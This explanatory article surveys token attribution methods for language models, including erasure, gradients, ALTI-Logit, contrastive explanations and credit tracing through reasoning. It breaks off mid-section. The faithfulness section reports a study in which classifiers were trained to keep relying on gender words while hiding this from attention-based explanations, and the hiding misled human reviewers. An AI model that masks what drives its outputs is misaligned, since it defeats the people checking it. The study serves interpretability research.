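# Token attribution in language models: input erasure, gradients and ALTI-Logit

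## What a token attribution score says about a language model

Token attribution methods give each token, or piece of a language model's input, a score for how much it contributed to the output. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, correctly predicts "has" rather than "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". These methods are meant to identify which earlier word led the model to predict "has".

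An English speaker would choose "has" because the verb's subject, "report", is singular. "Impressionists" is plural and stands right next to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "have". But predicting "has" does not by itself show that GPT-2 Small used "report". The model may have predicted "has" because that word is likelier after most text, or because the opening "A" signaled a singular. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this sentence to present ALTI-Logit, one of the methods for telling these possibilities apart.

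*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) formally defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, an output and a list of parts of the input, and returns an attribution score for each part. The score should reflect the part's influence. In this paper, a part has influence if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Other researchers define influence differently, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

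### From tokens to logits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small) that the model learned for that token in training. From the embeddings of the context tokens, the ones it has before it, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. This raw score is the logit. A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

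probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The sum is the same for "has" and "have", so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "has" is higher by 1, "has" is about 2.7 times as likely as "have". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. This is one reason to explain a target ("has") against a foil ("have") instead of explaining the target alone.

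A language model has a stack of layers between the embeddings and the logits (twelve in GPT-2 Small). At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding plus a code for the position. Each layer adds to this vector through two blocks, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network). A residual connection carries the vector past each block unchanged, so the block's output adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

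The attention block has several heads. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, and the weights sum to one. The head also transforms the vector at each of those positions with learned matrices, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds the weighted vectors. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Any information about "report" that is available when the model predicts the verb must therefore have reached the last position through attention, either directly or through a word in between, such as "about".

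The MLP block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each block, layer normalization centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. (Llama 2 and many later models only rescale.)

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving normalization aside, this gives:

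logit of "has" = (embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs) · column for "has"

Without normalization, the logit splits into one part for each block, because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With normalization, the split works only if we treat the divisor in the rescaling step as a fixed number, although it depends on the whole vector.

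### Three ways to score a token

Input erasure measures how a model's prediction changes when a token is removed. To score "report" in "A report about the Impressionists", one deletes it, runs the model on "A about the Impressionists", and records how far the preference for "has" over "have" falls. Scoring every token takes one run per token plus one for the intact sentence. Erasure is the simplest perturbation method; others, such as LIME and SHAP, remove many combinations of tokens and fit scores to the results. Because the shortened text is ungrammatical and out-of-distribution, the change in preference reflects both the loss of "report" and the oddness of the remaining text. The remaining "A" also suggests a singular noun, so "report" could get a low score even if the model normally relies on it.

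Gradient methods leave the text unchanged and measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each token's embedding. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all tokens at once. Each token gets hundreds of numbers, which the method condenses into one, for instance by taking their overall size. A slightly shifted embedding of "report" is usually not the embedding of any word, and sensitivity close to "report" may not predict what the model would do with "reports". Gradients can also saturate, which means that a token that matters a great deal may have a gradient near zero because the output has levelled off.

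In layer-wise decomposition, the analyst runs the model once and works out how much a token's information added to the logit. ALTI-Logit takes the amount that each attention layer added and splits it among the positions it came from. Since the vectors at those positions already blend several tokens, it then traces each share back to the input using ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which estimates how much of each input token is in each internal vector. The scores are signed, so a token can count for or against "has". They don't measure how the model would have behaved without the token. If another part of the network would have made up for a missing "report", decomposition can still give "report" a large score where erasure finds almost no effect.

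The three kinds of method can therefore disagree even when each is computed correctly, as they do on the Impressionists sentence. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using ALTI-Logit for debugging, alongside other methods, and advise against treating it as a definitive explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a method highlights "report" to explain why GPT-2 Small preferred "has". Most readers will agree with the highlight, because they would have used "report" to choose the verb themselves. Their agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect the model to use, while faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually used. If GPT-2 Small preferred "has" after any text, the highlight would be just as plausible but not faithful.

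An experiment shows how much the two can differ. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to tell from a short biography whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They included few women among the surgeons and few men among the other physicians, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." helped with the classification. One of their models, a recurrent network with an attention layer, reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words present and 93.3% without them. It placed about half of its attention on those words.

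They then trained the same kind of model with an added penalty for attention to gender words. Attention to those words fell to less than a tenth of a percent, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model without the gender words does not reach that accuracy, so the new model must still have been using them.

Three graduate students unfamiliar with the project looked at 50 predictions from each model, with words highlighted according to attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and 0% of the manipulated model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the original model 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. Three readers is a small sample, and the manipulated model had been trained to mislead, which is unusual. Still, its highlights fell on sensible words like "medicine" and gave the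 readers no reason for suspicion.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which helped establish the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness", warns that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since people will act on it. Faithfulness is also harder to check than plausibility, because nobody can look up what a model actually used and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it considers validating faithfulness an open problem.

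### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

The highlights in that experiment were attention weights, which many people still take for an attribution method. They are appealing because the model already computes them and they look like a table of which words each word draws on. The manipulated classifiers used two methods to keep relying on gender words while giving them tiny attention weights. The recurrent network passed the gender information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. A simpler model, which could not do this, learned vectors for the gender words that were long enough to influence the result even after being multiplied by a tiny weight. Ordinary transformers have versions of both problems, even though nobody has trained them to deceive.

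The first problem with attention weights is that they leave out vector size. A head passes on the weight multiplied by a transformed vector, so the weight is only one of the two factors, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out. Ignoring vector size matters most for the first token in a text. In GPT-2 Medium this token receives 52% of all attention, whatever it is, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that it receives almost 80% in a typical prompt to Llama 405B. Averaged attention for the Impressionists sentence would therefore probably single out "A" for reasons unrelated to grammar.

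However, attention heads seem to take little information from the first token. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the vectors in five open-weight models and found that the first token's vector is typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1, the token with the smaller weight contributes two and a half times as much. Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and the apostrophe's vector is the longest. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose vector is the shortest, and has almost no effect. On this account, a large weight on the first token often means that the head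 is inactive.

Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated what share of an attention block's output comes from other positions. For BERT-base, a model that fills in masked words, they got these averages:

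| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector sizes | 85.2% |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus layer normalization | 18.8% |

Most of each vector is carried over from the previous layer, although the attention weights alone make it look as if almost all of it comes from the surrounding tokens. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so the exact figures may not hold for models like GPT-2, but those models have the same residual connections.

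The remaining problem is that earlier layers mix information between tokens. An attention weight in layer eight refers to a position, and by then the vector at that position also contains information from other tokens. A head that attends to "about" may therefore be collecting information from "report". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that in BERT the original token is always the largest contributor to its own vector in the first three layers, and that strong mixing occurs from the third layer on.

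*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested BERT on sentences in which one known word decides the grammar of another. Raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did. Taking vector sizes into account helped considerably, but adding the residual connection and layer normalization made the deciding word seem unimportant again, layer by layer. Correcting attention weights for one omission at a time therefore does not always improve them.

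Attention weights seem to contain useful information for attribution, but it took a great deal of erasure to find out which heads carry it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging the weights over all heads works poorly for the model Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head, using the measured effects of random deletions as the standard. The weighted combination performed about as well as methods that carry out many deletions for every new text. The training took roughly 64,000 runs of the model.

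### What access each method needs

Erasure needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can run through a commercial API. These probabilities are enough to compute the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities because the softmax sum cancels. Gradient methods need the model's weights to run the backward pass, and ALTI-Logit needs them to decompose the layers' outputs. In practice, both require an open-weight model or internal access at the company that trained the model.

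Access varies even for erasure. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that the supported options differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On the company's developer forum, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posts a working request to a GPT-4.1 model for the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that these are unavailable for reasoning models, but the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained them from both models by switching reasoning off.

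If an interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and deleting "report" pushes "have" out of that list, the analyst knows only that the probability of "have" is below that of the twentieth token. If an interface returns no probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by sampling the answer many times and counting how often each token appears, but this takes far more runs and gives a rougher estimate.

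## Choosing the output, the comparison and the unit of text

The analyst has to decide what the scores should explain before computing them. The same method can rank the same tokens differently depending on which number represents the output, which alternative output (the foil) the analyst compares it with, and whether the analyst scores tokens, sentences or documents.

### Logit, probability or log-probability

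A token can raise the target's logit and still make the target less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "has" and "have" are the only candidates in the Impressionists sentence, and that "Impressionists" changes their logits like this:

| | Without "Impressionists" | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "has" | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Logit of "have" | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Probability of "has" | 95% | 73% | −22 points |
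| Log-probability of "has" | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Logit of "has" minus logit of "have" | 3 | 1 | −2 |

A plural noun could have this effect if it raised the logit of every verb, but raised that of "have" most. An analyst explaining the logit would then report that "Impressionists" supported "has", while one explaining the probability would report that it opposed "has".

Gradients differ in the same way:

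gradient of log-probability = gradient of the target's logit − average gradient of all logits, weighted by probability

gradient of probability = gradient of log-probability × the target's probability

The second formula multiplies every token's score by the same number, so a plain gradient gives the same ranking for probability and log-probability. Integrated Gradients can give different rankings because it adds up gradients at many points between a blank input and the real one, and the target's probability changes between those points. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47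 between log-probability and probability.

Another weakness of logits is that they can all shift by the same amount without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier altered to add the same amount to every logit. This amount depends strongly on one corner of the last feature map, so heatmaps computed from the logits become badly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities don't change.

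Probabilities avoid this problem but flatten out near certainty. If a token increases the lead of "has" over "have" from 0 to 2, the probability of "has" rises from 50% to 88%, but an increase from 5 to 7 raises it by less than one percentage point. Log-probability also flattens near certainty, but it can be summed over the tokens of a longer answer. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers gradient scores that explain the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence instead of a single token.

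### Target and foil

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Anything added to every logit cancels, and the difference keeps growing when the probability has levelled off. Attribution scores built on such a difference are called contrastive:

contrastive score of a token = its score for the target − its score for the foil

In the table above, input erasure gives "Impressionists" a score of 1 for "has" and 3 for "have", so its contrastive score is 1 − 3 = −2. Log-probabilities would give the same score, so an analyst who uses a foil doesn't need to choose between them and logits.

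*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) defines contrastive versions of erasure and two gradient methods. For gradient × input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding, the analyst can subtract the foil's score directly from the target's. For methods that score a token by the size of its gradient, the analyst has to subtract the gradients first and then take the size. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the target and (3, −1) for the foil. Adding absolute values gives both a size of 4, so subtracting the sizes gives zero. Subtracting the gradients first gives (0, 2), which has a size of 2. Ferrando and colleagues later used contrastive scores with ALTI-Logit.

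Yin and Neubig's main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Without a foil, gradient × input gives the most credit to "from". That is reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose this particular verb. Against "crying", the important word is "dog". Against "walking", it is "stop", which suggests that something unwelcome follows. Invented scores show how the subtraction produces this result:

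| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" − "crying" | "barking" − "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| "dog" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "from" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"From" supports all three verbs equally, so it drops out.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrast helps in general, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. They took sentences from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the foil is "herself" and the word that decides between them is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding word for five grammatical phenomena and checked how high each method ranked it. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes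 second.

Contrastive scores did better overall, while ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The gain from contrast tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the verb or pronoun it governs. In sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", which has the same structure as the Impressionists sentence, contrast raised the reciprocal rank of gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.63, compared with 0.49 for random scores. In phrases like "this mouse", where the deciding word comes immediately before the target, contrast lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51. The 0.98 probably overstates how well gradient × input identifies the deciding word, because the method usually favours the preceding token anyway.

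In a user study, Yin and Neubig also showed ten graduate students in machine learning the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked them to guess which word GPT-2 had preferred. They chose the sentences so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
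| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast added about 1.5 points to accuracy, a small gain that was only just statistically significant. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the students guessed at roughly chance level regardless of what they were shown.

Contrast seems to matter less when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations on four text classification datasets, using three types of model in three sizes each. The explanations largely agreed, and both kinds were equally good at matching the words that human annotators had marked. Part of this agreement may be a mathematical consequence of having few classes. With only two, the gradient of the log-probability is the contrastive gradient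 multiplied by a constant, so explaining one class already compares it with the other.

### When there is no natural foil

The grammatical foil for "has" is "have", but a character's name in a story or the third sentence of a summary has no such obvious foil. The second most likely token is easy to pick, but it may be a near-synonym of the target, in which case the scores explain only why the model chose one wording over another.

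An analyst without a foil can use log-probability instead. Its gradient is an average of the contrastive gradients against every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. Averaging mixes the different reasons for a prediction, so if "dog" receives a high score, the analyst can't tell whether it helped to rule out "crying" or some other verb.

*CELL your Model* (2024) replaces the foil with a scoring function that a user can interpret. The method changes parts of the prompt, generates a new response, and uses the function to compare it with the original response. This works for whole responses, but the result depends on the chosen function, much as a contrastive score depends on the foil.

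If someone else asks why a model gave an answer, the analyst also has to find out which alternative they had in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports that people infer the unstated alternative from what the questioner probably expected to happen. Language models did not reproduce these inferences consistently, so letting a model choose the alternative is risky.

### Tokens, words, sentences and documents

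Tokens are often too small to be useful units. A tokenizer may split "Impressionists" into several pieces, and a reader wants one score for the word. Someone checking an answer against ten retrieved documents wants ten scores. The usual solution is to compute token scores and combine them, but the way of combining them can decide which unit comes first:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
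|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten tokens with 0.1 each | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Sentence A has the higher sum, but sentence B has the higher maximum and mean. Summing favours long units, while taking the maximum misses evidence spread over many tokens. With signed scores, a sum can also be close to zero when strong evidence for the target cancels strong evidence against it.

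The choice does not always matter in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combines token scores into a score for each worked example in a prompt, and finds the same overall pattern whether it sums the token scores or takes their maximum. Treating each example as a single unit from the start, by averaging its embeddings, also makes little difference, except for one method on one task.

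Erasure can score a sentence directly by removing all of it at once, without combining token scores. The result may differ from the sum of the token scores. For example, if a sentence mentions a name twice, removing one mention may change nothing because the other remains, so both get scores near zero, but removing the sentence deletes both. Regression over many random erasures can also detect such effects. Erasing whole sentences takes fewer runs than erasing single tokens, but it doesn't show which word mattered.

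Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* for using the sentence as the unit when analysing text that a model writes while reasoning. They found that a few sentences, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks, have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows.

### When the model's own words become input

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The log-probability of a whole answer is therefore a sum:

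log-probability of the answer = sum of the log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the answer so far

An analyst can explain this sum instead of a single token. When Pan, Liu and colleagues, whose method for reasoning models is discussed below, explained only the last token of an answer, they found far less of the relevant evidence. But if the answer is longer than one token, the analyst must also decide whether the model's own words can receive credit.

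In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est". If the French words stay in the input but only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Each result is correct for a different question. Nguyen therefore proposes that every attribution come with a "contract" that states the number being explained, the output, what stays fixed, how the model generates its text, and which features can receive credit.

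On the 120 questions, with all tokens eligible, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the first token. Excluding the model's words changed the order of the prompt tokens: the new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

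Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. For example, the words just before a false statement in a summary may receive most of the attribution. The scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, so they don't establish that the source document played no part.

Excluding the model's own words from the ranking solves only part of the problem. If a model copies a number from the prompt into its reasoning, and then from its reasoning into the answer, the number in the prompt may have no direct effect on the answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a retrieval task with Qwen-3 8B. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of the decisive prompt tokens that the scores recovered fell from 26% to below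 10%, even with the model's own words excluded. The figures are only illustrative because the pilot used a single example.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

To find the prompt's indirect influence, an analyst can explain the reasoning as well and pass its credit back. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It works with any method that can score earlier text for its effect on later text:

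1. Score every earlier sentence for its contribution to each sentence the model wrote.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide the scores for each written sentence by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Start from the answer and pass the credit of each written sentence back to the sentences that contributed to it, until all of it reaches the prompt.

Take a prompt with two sentences, P1 and P2, a reasoning sentence R, and an answer. Suppose the scores for R are 3 for P1 and 1 for P2, and those for the answer are 1 for P1, −2 for P2 and 4 for R. After steps 2 and 3, R draws 0.75 from P1 and 0.25 from P2, while the answer draws 0.2 from P1, nothing from P2 and 0.8 from R. Step 4 then gives:

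P1 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

P2 = 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2

For longer texts, Walker and Ewetz put the shares in a matrix A and compute A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This equals A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up the credit along paths of one, two, three and more steps.

In the example, P2 ends up with positive credit even though it counted directly against the answer, because step 2 discarded its negative score. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores could make the totals grow very large or change sign, and that dropping steps 2 and 3 gave worse results in most of their tests. The calculation assumes that the answer draws on R in the same proportions as R draws on the prompt. If R contains two facts and the answer uses only one, the source of the other fact still gets credit.

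Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up only the prompt's direct scores, using five attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test, they mixed irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured what proportion of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With erasure on the smallest Llama model, for example, the proportion rose from 24% to 42%. This measure assumes that all relevant sentences matter about equally. They also ran removal tests, deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 of these comparisons, though some margins were tiny.

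CAGE needs scores for every sentence the model wrote, which becomes slow when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats a whole stretch of output as one target. In each attention head, a source token's transformed vector is the same for every later position, and only the weight changes. FlashTrace therefore adds up the weights first and multiplies once:

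contribution of a source token to a stretch of text = its transformed vector × sum of its attention weights over that stretch

It then adds up the target's own vectors and measures how much shorter the total becomes without this contribution. After scoring all earlier tokens for the answer, FlashTrace makes a second pass with the reasoning as the target, in which each reasoning token counts in proportion to the credit it has just received. The final score of a prompt token is:

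score from the first pass + share of credit that went to the reasoning × score from the second pass

If a prompt token gets a score of 0.05 in the first pass and 0.5 in the second, and the reasoning gets 0.8 in the first, the token's final score is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45. Any credit the second pass assigns to the reasoning stays there unless the analyst adds more passes.

For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. In a task where Qwen-3 8B followed a value through a chain of ten variables, FlashTrace ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 17% for the best competitor. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace works less well when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that it sometimes gives too much credit to formatting and connecting words.

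It is less clear that FlashTrace works because it passes credit back. Pan and colleagues ran removal tests with different numbers of extra passes on MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The main score, where lower is better, was 0.127 with no extra pass, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while the best competing method scored 0.146. On these questions, FlashTrace's advantage seems to come from treating the output as a whole. However, the test may be poorly suited to showing whether passing credit back helps, because it measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. A prompt token that shaped only the reasoning counts even if the answer did not depend on it.

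*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. It follows direct and indirect contributions through the model's written reasoning, so parts of an image can receive credit alongside the words of the prompt.

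## Computing input erasure

An erasure score is the difference between two runs of the model:

score of token i = output(full input) − output(input without token i)

The output is the number that the analyst has chosen to explain, and a negative score means that the token lowered it. With a foil, the contrastive score of Yin and Neubig becomes:

contrastive score of token i = [target(full) − target(without i)] − [foil(full) − foil(without i)]

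This equals the target's lead over the foil with the token present, minus its lead with the token absent.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasure as a general way to analyse neural language models. They erased words from film reviews and measured how much worse a sentiment classifier then predicted the correct label. To get a word's score, they divided the change in the label's negative log-probability by its original value, a step that Yin and Neubig's formula leaves out. In one classifier, "masterpiece" got an average score of 104. Scores that large arise easily when the classifier was almost certain of the correct label before the erasure, because the divisor is then close to zero.

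Li and colleagues also used negative scores to find the causes of errors. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" cut the negative log-probability of the correct label by 90%, so this word had pushed the classifier toward the wrong label.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the next word after "A report about the Impressionists" and after three shortened versions. The scores are differences in log-probability.

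| Input | "has" | "have" | Score for "has" | Score for "have" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Without "report" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Without "the" | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Without "Impressionists" | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 4.61 | 5.30 | −0.69 |

Without a foil, "Impressionists" gets by far the highest score for "has", because a verb can hardly follow "A report about the" and deleting the noun makes both verbs very unlikely. The deletion lowers the probability of "have" by a larger factor than that of "has", so the contrastive score of "Impressionists" is negative, which means it favours "have". "Report" gets the highest contrastive score because deleting it removes the four-to-one lead of "has" over "have".

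The foil cancels only the damage that affects both verbs equally. If broken grammar lowers the score for "has" more than for "have", the difference remains in the contrastive score.

### Ways to remove a token

The formula doesn't specify what "without token i" means. There are five common choices, and they give the model quite different inputs:

| How to remove "report" | Positions of the other tokens | What the model receives |
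|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Later tokens move forward by one | Real words in an ungrammatical sequence |
| Set its embedding to zero | Unchanged | A vector that belongs to no word |
| Block attention to it in every layer | Unchanged, with a gap | A sentence with one unreadable position |
| Substitute a neutral token | Unchanged if one token replaces one | A placeholder that may be rare or absent in training |
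| Average over plausible replacements | Unchanged | Many sentences, most of them fluent |

Deletion is the simplest method and works through any interface that returns probabilities. In GPT-2, deleting a word also changes the position code of every later word, so a score can include an effect of that shift. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text but can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), whose method appears below, gives an example in which one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third begins with "He". Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

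Setting a token's word embedding to zero, as in Yin and Neubig's definition, keeps the other words in their positions, but the erased position can still affect the prediction. In GPT-2, its position embedding remains, and layer normalization scales it up to the standard size. Attention also adds information from earlier words to this position, and later tokens can still attend to it.

Blocking attention prevents the other positions from reading the token at all. The analyst has to block it in every layer and head, because a single open head could pass the information on. This requires control over the model's internal computation, so it doesn't work through an ordinary API. Two tokens cause particular trouble:

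- Blocking the first token, where inactive heads put most of their weight, pushes that weight onto other words. The resulting change in output may have nothing to do with what the first token means.
- Blocking attention to the last token, here "Impressionists", leaves its embedding in the residual stream from which the model predicts the next word.

A neutral token has its own effect on the output. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show this in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills short inputs up to a fixed length, lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma carries almost no information about the film, so most of the drop probably comes from the strange input. GPT-2 has neither a padding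 token nor a token for unknown words, so the analyst has to pick an ordinary token with a meaning of its own.

Some methods replace a token with a similar word instead of a neutral one. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) does this for models that return only text. The method swaps a token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and samples many answers to the original prompt and to each changed one. It then tests whether the new answers differ from the original ones more than the original ones differ from each other, so that random variation isn't counted as an effect. The score depends heavily on the neighbours. Replacing "report" with "study" leaves the subject singular, so "report" would get a low score even if it alone made the verb singular.

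### Averaging over plausible replacements

Input marginalization, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, avoids choosing a single replacement. It asks a second model, BERT, how likely each word is in the gap and averages the outputs accordingly:

output without token i = sum over all words w of P(w | the other tokens) × output(input with w in place of token i)

In the film review, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability of a positive rating to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. A full average would take more than 30,000 runs per token, one for each vocabulary entry. Kim and colleagues skip all words with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the likelihoods of the rest. They then score the token by the change in log-odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability.

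Zero erasure replaces tokens with the padding token. In a comparison on 500 film reviews, words that annotators had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. This mainly shows that marginalization gives more plausible scores, which may not reflect the classifier's behaviour more accurately, since a classifier could be relying on neutral words.

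A second test replaced the highest-ranked tokens one after another and measured the area under the curve of the falling prediction, where lower is better. Marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for the padding token and 0.517 for an unknown-word token. The gain is modest, and the test may favour marginalization because both draw replacements from BERT.

Marginalization also changes what the score measures, which becomes how much a token adds beyond what the other words suggest. The words likely to fill the gap in "A ___ about the Impressionists" are "book", "film", "lecture" and other singular nouns, because "A" rules out plurals. All of them take "has", so "report" would get a score near zero even if the model determined the subject's number directly from that word. If BERT assigns nearly all the probability to the original word, the average comes almost entirely from the original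 sentence, so the score must be close to zero.

Marginalization can have an advantage when a token's likely alternatives differ from it in meaning. In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, "bit" softens the criticism, since a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Marginalization captured this effect by giving "bit" a negative score for the negative rating, while zero erasure missed it.

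### What erasure costs

Erasing tokens one at a time takes one run per token plus one for the full input, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 2,001 runs. Marginalization takes many more. Each erasure run takes less compute than generating a new answer, because the model only has to compute the probability of an existing answer. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

In models like GPT-2, a token's vectors do not depend on later tokens, so the analyst can store the vectors for the tokens before the erased one and recompute only the rest. This saves about half of the work on average. Scoring every token of a long document still takes a lot of computation, and erasing tokens in combination takes far more.

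### When tokens overlap or work together

Removing one token at a time can go wrong when the effect of one token depends on another. Take two inputs, a and b, which are 1 when present and 0 when removed. In the first case either input is enough to produce the output, and in the second the output needs both:

| Output | Both present | One removed | Both removed | Erasure score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
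| a + b − ab (either suffices) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| ab (both needed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

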